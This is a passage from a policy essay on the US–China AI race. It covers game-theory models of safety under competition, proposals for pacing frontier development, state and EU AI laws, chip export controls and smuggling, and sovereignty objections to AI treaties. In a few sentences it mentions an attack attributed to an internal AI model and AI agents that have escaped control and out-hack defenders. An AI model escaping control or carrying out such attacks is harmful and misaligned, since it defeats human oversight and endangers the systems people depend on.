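Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, and its payoff then equals the safety it chose. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), which is better as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. In equilibrium the leader therefore chooses safety Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, and wins.

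With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when enmity is 1 and 50% when enmity is 0.4. When enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. So a lead lets the leader take precautions, much as in Amodei's argument, but the same lead allows more of them when the rivals mind each other's success less.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the third column, the teams don't even know their own capability, so each of *n* teams chooses safety 1/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1.

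| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely. So does having more teams, because the best two are then usually closer together. Similarly, in a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan cites in his work on prizes, an industry with fixed resources puts more of them into speed when it is more fragmented.

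More surprisingly, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risk, since they can see when the race is close and how much safety they must give up to stay in it. This seems to weigh against transparency, though the teams choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to each other, so none of them can offer to slow down if a rival does the same.

### When rivals hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, either can happen, so each company's expectations about the other may decide the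 outcome. Faster safety research and more patience also favour pacing.

In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races, even while the leader pauses. Once the two are level, both hold back, provided they aren't too far ahead of safety. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the leader has to stop holding back at that point. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that maximise profit, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments that fear military defeat may be less willing than companies to let a rival draw level.

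The newer model's result on information is the reverse of the older one's. If a company can hide its best AI systems for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. The older model assumes that rivals will race anyway, while in the newer one they might cooperate if they could see what the others were doing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simpler game with similar thresholds. Two developers who are always safe get 59 points each. If only one is unsafe, the safe one gets 5.4 points and the unsafe one gets 121.6 if it escapes disaster. Two unsafe developers get 68 each if they escape disaster. When the chance of disaster is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be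 safe, and between those figures either outcome is stable. Even in this simple game, careful development can be stable only if people believe that unsafe development is more likely than not to end in disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, racing improves a country's chance of winning by less when luck matters more than effort. Against an equally capable rival that pauses, racing raises the chance from 50% to 73% if the uncertainty about the technology is 0.15 on the model's scale, but only to 56% if it is 0.6.

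*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is much more pessimistic and treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone is always less secure. This result follows almost directly from the definition, which leaves out disasters that harm both sides. The model is probably fairly accurate for governments that don't believe in such disasters, but it could stop being accurate if they changed their minds.

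### The June and July statements

Anthropic had already made a conditional offer in June 2026. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company proposed that leading laboratories slow down or pause frontier training through a joint mechanism, to gain time for safety research. Anthropic based the offer partly on evidence that the length of tasks models could complete had been doubling about every four months, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. The commentary stresses that the offer was strictly limited.

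The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July and had nearly 1,400 signatures by mid-September. Its signers ask for tools, mostly ways for companies and countries to show that they are keeping their promises. Leicht and Singer warn that the science behind these tools is still at an early stage. The letter doesn't call for an immediate slowdown or specify how much the United States should slow down alone.

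Both statements call for joint restraint, which doesn't use up anyone's lead, but they leave open what to do if China refuses. Amodei's limit is meant to answer that question.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, so no plausible American lead is long enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. He and Amodei seem to agree on the arithmetic but not on how much time safety needs. A lead plus some dependence on American models might be nearly enough if safety needs a year or two, but no value of *d* that anyone has seriously suggested would be enough if it needs ten.

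### Whether restraint hands over the lead

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (*UnHerd*), Leavy (2026) shares Trump's view that what matters is who wins. By the arithmetic above, a slowdown within the limit doesn't put China ahead, but it narrows the American lead every month. An American government might reasonably want to keep a margin in case it has overestimated that lead.

Keeping a lead also matters for safety. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that every month of lead counts, because a tight race at the most dangerous stage would push both sides to drop their precautions. A country that uses up its lead by slowing down now won't have it at that stage. But waiting too long brings the late-slowdown problem in Gan's model. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the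 risks, but he thinks today's models can. This is a good reason not to have slowed down earlier, but it doesn't show that slowing down now is better than doing so a year from now.

Amodei returned to the worry about China in November. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replied that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. But Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

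Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that nobody has specified which capability the lead refers to. One country could have the best model at mathematics while the other has more robots in its factories. A high leaderboard ranking adds to a country's military power only if the country can also build drones, train units and keep them supplied. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capability gap would be dangerous, how large it would have to be and how long it would last.

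This is a serious problem for the calculation, because *L* differs for each capability, as the gaps for office work and hacking show. If the fear is AI-driven drones, the relevant lead may depend more on factories, where China is strong, and slowing American model training might change it very little. A government could follow Amodei's limit only after choosing how to measure the lead.

Shultz also questions the assumption that Chinese developers would be more reckless. He says Amodei offers no evidence for it, and he doubts that American companies are preventing these risks as carefully as Amodei claims. Gan simply assumes in his model that the follower learns half as much as the leader from each month of safety research. If Chinese developers were about as careful as American ones, being overtaken would still matter for military power but much less for the risk of losing control of AI.

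*America First* takes the most optimistic view of acting alone. If Chinese laboratories make progress largely by copying public American models, releasing those models more slowly might slow everyone without a treaty. American companies could keep advancing privately. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on public American models, which is essentially *d*. But private progress would be an odd form of pacing. The Hugging Face incident mostly involved an internal model, so slower public releases alone would not have prevented it.

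### Extending the lead to buy time

The United States could try to lengthen its lead as well as using it to slow down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended this among other preparations when it examined the July letter. It proposes tighter controls on chips and on the machines that make them, action against distillation, better protection of model weights against theft, and enough electricity for American data centres. A longer lead would give the government more time to manage the automation of AI research, and more leverage in talks. Anthropic had argued in May that the main task was to avoid squandering the advantage.

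Slowing down and stopping China from copying complement each other, even though American restraint slows China only because China copies. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from copying, and the leader manages to stop all of it. The follower then moves at half pace, whatever the leader does. If the leader also moves at half pace, its eight-month lead lasts indefinitely, whereas with copying it would be gone after 32 months. If the leader pauses completely, the follower catches up after 16 months either way. In practice nobody could stop all copying, and a follower that lost access might put more effort into its own research.

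IFP is also more cautious than Amodei about when to slow down. It calls "pacing" a vague term and would make the policy conditional. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster than today. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating their research, but as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities. Because the evidence is mixed, it makes sense to prepare before slowing down, as long as the preparations don't outlast the lead.

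A policy that lengthens the American lead can also be dangerous, because it could give China a reason to act sooner. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

### Chinese readings

Chinese officials reacted to Amodei's essay mainly as a plan to contain China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as "fearmongering". The technology commentator Xiang Ligang said in the newspaper *Global Times* that Amodei wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models, even though he accepts that pacing will eventually need China's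 cooperation. Xiang also said that Amodei openly seeks to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

The *Global Times* is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote, so this is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think. But Xiang's point is fair. Under Amodei's plan, the United States slows down only while it is ahead, and it tries to extend its lead. China would gain little by slowing down in return, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

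China's refusal to slow down may not last. Leicht and Singer think that it reflects current relations with Washington, and that China's position could change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a follower races until it has caught up, even if it would then be willing to hold back, so China's refusal while it is behind is weak evidence of what it would do at parity.

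## Deciding what to do without waiting for other countries

Of the policies a government can adopt alone, slowing AI development depends most on what rivals do. A government can also regulate how people use AI at home, set rules for developers on its territory, set conditions for access to its market, restrict what rivals can buy, and protect its people from AI systems wherever they come from. Most of these policies can work even if China doesn't hold back, but each works only under certain conditions.

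### Harms that stay in one country

When a harmful decision and the people it affects are in the same country, that country's rules work regardless of what other countries do. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The protection this gave people in the Netherlands didn't depend on whether other governments kept similar systems.

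Such rules can still fail, but usually for domestic reasons. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit of any automated tool that plays a large part in their hiring. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part to be covered, so many of the others may have been within the law. The city could fix this by defining more tightly which tools are covered, without needing any foreign government to agree.

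### Rules for developers at home

A government that hosts frontier developers can regulate a large share of the world's frontier AI development with an ordinary law. California is the extreme case, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Its first attempt, SB 1047, would have required shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing before and after release, and strict liability for developers, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, then signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after changes that brought it closer to California's law, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

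| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Reporting required | Yearly from 2028 |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's public account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. California's law also protects whistleblowers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations. New York uses the same revenue threshold, and its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*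 (2026). For the smallest companies covered, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity probably deters violations more than the fine does.

These laws can regulate more of a company's internal activity than any rule on sales abroad. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then, but it didn't prevent the attack. It requires developers to explain their precautions and report failures, but mostly lets them choose which precautions to take.

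Although the three states cover a large share of the risk, their laws may reduce it only slightly. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing frontier AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Illinois's audits are a real addition because an outsider will check whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic has already committed to admitting outside evaluators, but a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

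Congress may replace all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a later Senate draft that would also override them, but in exchange would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a model would probably remove more risk than all three state laws together, if the government were willing to use it against an American company.

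### Exporting rules through a large market

A country with few frontier developers can still influence developers abroad if they want its customers. Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, gives five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), and AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | What it means | How well AI fits |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market costs companies more than complying | Well for paid services, poorly for free open-weight models |
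| Regulatory capacity | Officials have the powers and skill to enforce the rules | Strong powers, few specialists |
| Strict rules | The rules are tougher than those elsewhere | Well, though the EU has postponed some |
| Inelastic targets | Companies can't escape by moving | Well for use in Europe, poorly for training |
| Non-divisibility | One product for the whole world is cheaper than several | Mixed |

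The last condition matters most. A developer trains a frontier model once and can hardly assess the risk of a pathogen separately for each country. If European law makes a company test a model for dangerous skills, customers everywhere benefit. A chatbot's features are much easier to regulate country by country, since a company can switch them off in one country and leave them on in others.

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models followed in August with a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers did not sign. This is roughly what Bradford's conditions predict. American companies that sell services in Europe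 have good reason to cooperate, while a Chinese company that releases its model weights for free loses little by ignoring the code.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, have fared worse. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, and Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the schedule. Because the rules have not yet applied, there are no results for other governments to copy. Some have copied the general approach, notably South Korea, whose comprehensive AI law took effect in January 2026.

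The products that companies withheld from Europe are weaker evidence against the AI Act than people often suppose. Apple held back its AI features until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's 2024 licence for its first Llama models that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection law. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied. They do show that companies can fairly easily offer AI products in some markets and not others, so a company that changes its practices for Europe can keep its old ones elsewhere.

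### Restricting what rivals can buy

Export controls are the only unilateral policy here that directly affects a rival's developers. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls would achieve little if they covered only chips made in the United States.

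The United States has often changed its policy on selling AI chips to China. It tightened its export controls in 2023. In April 2025 it stopped sales of a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, and in July it allowed that chip again. In December 2025 it announced that it would let China buy the H200. McGuire objected in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. The conditions published in the Federal Register the next month included a laboratory check of every shipment and a list of remote users in China and several other countries.

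The remote users matter because a company can train a model on chips without importing them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China's supply of computing power was equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it came from chips made by Chinese companies and from foreign chips that Chinese customers used remotely through the cloud.

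A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop people from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

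"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by renting 500 chips in each of 20 connected buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

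#### Smuggling

Many chips get past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute there. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the smuggling alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of illegal-chip sellers in China by how much each probably sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

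Two cases account for nearly nine tenths of the documented total, which suggests that catching a few large operators could matter more than policing thousands of small ones. One involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, but nobody has proved the allegations in court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about the company. Universities already on a blacklist have also obtained chips, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

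Even so, smuggling does not make the controls pointless. Without the smuggled third of its compute, China's research would have slowed by only a little under a fifth, according to the rough square-root relation that Parrack uses. The United States still has several times as much compute as China, and smugglers charge up to twice the normal price.

#### Chinese chips as a substitute

China can also make its own chips, and the controls give it more reason to, but so far it hasn't come close to replacing Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor data. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output, already small compared with Nvidia's, could shrink to around 1% of it by 2028, according to Epoch AI's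 *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Switching chips has slowed Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a new DeepSeek model. Developers have also learned to get more from the hardware they have, a form of substitution that customs controls cannot stop.

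#### Effects on Chinese developers

Evidence on the new rule is only weeks old and comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. American companies' defences against distillation had already helped to delay it, and a source said the new rule could delay it further. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same two pressures across the industry.

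On 23 November, however, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times that size. If that is right, the restrictions may delay Chinese models less than the companies fear. Companies under pressure from a new rule also have some reason to exaggerate its effect, because they want other governments to oppose it.

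Export controls have drawbacks for the country that imposes them. In 2025 China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets, and according to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary said the United States had to resume chip sales to get them back. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the latest curbs could strain the truce between the two countries again. The curbs could make an agreement on AI safety harder to reach, or they could give the United States something to trade for one.

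The controls also don't make developers more careful. They reduce how much a rival can build, and a developer with less compute may skip safety work to keep up. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, so some of their compute may speed up frontier AI development.

### Protecting people from systems built anywhere

A vaccine or a software patch works wherever the attack comes from. This makes defence the most reliable unilateral policy for a country that builds no frontier AI and has no chips to withhold.

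The WannaCry attack of May 2017, an example from before modern AI, locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, and the attackers had used a technique leaked from an American intelligence agency. No British rule could have bound North Korea or the agency, but hospitals that had installed a patch Microsoft released two months earlier were protected against that technique.

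Disease surveillance works much the same way. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, probably brought in by someone who had received a live vaccine abroad. Health authorities offered a booster to every child in London aged one to nine, and nobody in Britain developed paralysis. The scientists didn't need to know who had brought the virus in, and they would have detected a deliberate release just as well.

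The two-country example shows how valuable defences can be. Country A's restriction cut the chance of a disaster from 19% to 11.8% if B did nothing, but only to 17.7% if B sped up. If B did nothing, defences that cut A's own losses in any disaster by 38% would help A's people as much as the restriction. If B sped up, the defences would need to cut those losses by only 7%. Defences such as vaccines also give B little reason to speed up.

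Open-weight models lag behind closed ones by a few months, so defenders have about that long to act before comparable open-weight models are available. A government could use those months to have the best closed models search the software of hospitals and power companies for flaws, and then make sure that somebody repairs them. The repairs are probably the harder part, since WannaCry spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier.

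A country's own defences have limits. The fastest Covid-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval, and a worse pathogen could do enormous damage in that time. Defences at home also do not protect people in other countries. And it is hard to say what would protect a country against AI agents that had escaped control and were better at hacking than anyone defending it.

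### Whether acting first brings others along

People who favour acting alone often say that others will follow. Two precedents support this to some extent.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for a treaty. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30% and to stop adding production capacity. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs.

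Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) how the earlier rules affected the talks. At first they got in the way, because the countries that had banned spray cans proposed a worldwide ban on them, while the Europeans proposed a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side was asking the other to adopt a rule whose costs it had already borne itself. Later, the prospect of more American rules helped, because American producers didn't want to face limits that their European competitors could ignore. In 1986 they came out in favour of international limits.

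The Montreal Protocol was signed nine years after the United States banned most CFC aerosols. In that time, world consumption of CFCs fell and then rose again as other uses grew. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and chemical companies were becoming more confident that they could make substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The American ban probably helped, but nobody can say whether it would have led to a treaty without these other changes.

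AI laws may create a similar interest. A developer that must pay for audits in Illinois has a reason to want its foreign competitors to pay for them too. It has an equally good reason to ask Congress to abolish the audit requirement, and lobbying Congress is usually easier than negotiating a treaty.

The other, more troubling precedent began on 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Britain had already proposed a treaty, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The Soviets dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

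The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention had no inspections that could have exposed the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had really stopped.

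Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons helped to produce a treaty but didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing them. The United States could accept that risk because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological ones had much military use. They also worried that such cheap weapons would help weaker countries. Frontier AI, by contrast, is expensive, useful and mostly in the hands of the strongest countries, so the United States would lose far more if it gave up the technology and China cheated.

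Alibek's account also suggests that restraint persuades a rival only if the rival can see it. Soviet scientists couldn't look inside every American laboratory, whereas anyone could check whether American shops still sold CFC spray cans. A rival would also struggle to see that an AI developer had quietly delayed a training run. A law requiring published frameworks and outside audits is at least partly visible from abroad, so it may influence China more than a stricter policy that nobody abroad can confirm.

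### Whether domestic rules hand victory to China

The main objection to national AI rules in the United States is that they will let China win. The strength of this objection depends on what a rule requires developers to do. A rule that delays the training or use of new models, such as the 90-day wait that Lifland examined, reduces the US lead, but a disclosure rule takes developers hardly any time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

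California's law had been in force for almost ten months when two Californian companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, took the top five places in Artificial Analysis's new index. They might have done slightly better without the law, but it clearly hasn't made them lose the lead. They can also afford compliance staff more easily than their rivals could. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from AI.

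The AI Act can't be the main reason that Europe, which has the strictest law, has almost no frontier developers. Europe was far behind the United States, with much less investment and compute, well before the Act's duties applied, so it is a weaker counterexample than it looks.

Some rules push companies to invent things. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from 2023, gives the example of a 1974 American law that limited how much cardholders could lose to credit card fraud. The card networks had to bear the rest of the losses, and they later built a fraud detection system that was one of the first commercial uses of neural networks. This suggests that a developer's compliance costs aren't always a loss to the country, though one success doesn't show that AI rules will usually pay for themselves.

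The objection is also wrong about China, which regulates its own AI companies. China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022, on deepfakes and other synthetic media since January 2023, and on generative AI services since August 2023. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination. These pre-release requirements are heavier than any in SB 53.

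The Chinese government has also accepted large economic losses for political control. *Regulate or Compete?* notes that China's 2021 crackdown on technology companies wiped about $1 trillion off their market value. More recently, China restricted imports of an Nvidia chip that the United States was willing to let the company sell. A government that put winning the AI race above everything else would not have taken either step.

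These rules are much less reassuring about risks that cross borders, because they mostly concern the content that AI services provide to people in mainland China. The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use, and a company can publish open-weight models abroad without putting them through the same process. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological weapons, but it is voluntary. China's rules are therefore good evidence that a country can regulate AI strictly and stay close to the frontier, but they do little to show that Chinese developers take the precautions that matter most to people abroad.

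## Weighing sovereignty and the costs of international rules

A government can repeal its own AI rules whenever it likes, but it gives up some of that freedom when it accepts an international rule. People usually call this a loss of sovereignty. "Sovereignty" covers four objections that need different answers: nobody may impose rules on a state without its consent, voters can't easily change a treaty, countries have different values, and inspectors would learn secrets.

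### Consent

A treaty generally binds only the states that join it, so a country that dislikes the terms of an AI treaty can refuse to sign. Signing is itself a use of sovereignty, as an international court held in 1923 in a dispute over Germany's Kiel Canal. *The case for global governance of AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2024) adds that states have already accepted common rules for aviation and nuclear technology.

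The objection is stronger when a country would lose a lot by refusing. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, countries without a certificate would lose export markets and perhaps their supply of chips. A small country that imports all its chips could hardly refuse, even if it had no part in writing the standards. Some pressure is probably necessary, since a treaty without it would be easy to ignore. But a country has a stronger claim to help write the rules when it has less freedom to stay out.

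### Voters and treaties

A newly elected parliament can repeal a domestic AI law by majority vote, but to change a treaty it has to persuade foreign governments that don't answer to its voters. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because today's government might agree to a limit that later evidence shows to be far too strict or too lax.

Coeckelbergh replies that global governance doesn't require a world government and could be more democratic than the United Nations is now. He concedes that the UN's advisory body on AI had a rather selective membership, so his reply is mostly a hope about institutions that don't exist yet.

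A better reply is that most treaties let countries leave. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time after a change of president. But if a country can leave easily, others can't rely on its promise. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a first bomb. In AI, three months is about half of the American lead over China. A longer notice period would make the promise more reliable, but it would also bind voters for longer.

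National laws also have a democratic gap, since most users of American AI have no vote on American AI law. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He meant this as a sign of success.

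### Values and acceptable risk

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means. They cite research showing that people disagree about how an AI model should behave even within a single country, and expect more disagreement between countries. They also worry that a treaty limiting what models can do would restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

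Coeckelbergh answers that human rights treaties have partly succeeded despite similar disagreements, and that ethical frameworks for AI list surprisingly similar values. The similarity is weak evidence of shared values, because governments can agree on a word like "fairness" while each means something different by it. China requires providers to test chatbots for political subversion, and no American government could adopt that rule. Differences in values are therefore a good reason to keep rules on content and bias national. They are a much weaker reason to reject an international rule against helping people make pathogens, because hardly any government wants its citizens to make them.

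Governments could still disagree about how much risk to accept. A government whose citizens are dying of malaria might reasonably want to release, sooner than a richer country would, a model that speeds up drug research. If only its own people bear the risk, it has a good claim to decide. But if the risk is a contagious disease, a government that accepts a 1% chance of an outbreak accepts it for its neighbours too.

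### Secrets and defence

McBride and Thierer's most practical objection is that AI agreements would be hard to verify. Building nuclear weapons takes scarce materials and bulky equipment, which inspectors can count. To check compliance with an AI agreement, they argue, states would probably need deep access to one another's models, training data and code, which competitors are very unlikely to grant. An inspector who learned how a laboratory trained its best model could share the method with competitors at home and erase much of the laboratory's lead.

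This fear has a precedent. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, recalls that in 2001, after a decade of talks, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials said that inspections would endanger defence and commercial secrets without reliably catching violators. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification early.

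The Chemical Weapons Convention is more encouraging. Its inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997, under rules that protect confidential information. AI companies have also admitted outsiders, as OpenAI did with METR, but an invited American non-profit is much easier to admit than an inspector from a rival country. A Chinese inspector might be able to check an American laboratory without learning too much, but that depends on verification methods that are still at an early stage.

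Governments have mostly avoided the military side of this problem by leaving defence out of international AI rules. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024 as the first binding treaty on the subject, excludes national defence. Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law.

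These exemptions make agreement easier, but they leave out some of the most dangerous systems. They are also hard to apply to general-purpose models, since the same model can help a bank's programmers and an army's hackers. The AI Act deals with this by covering a military system once somebody also uses it for civilian purposes. If a treaty limiting frontier training had such an exemption, a country could move a forbidden project to its defence ministry, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect it of doing so.

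### Control that a country has already lost

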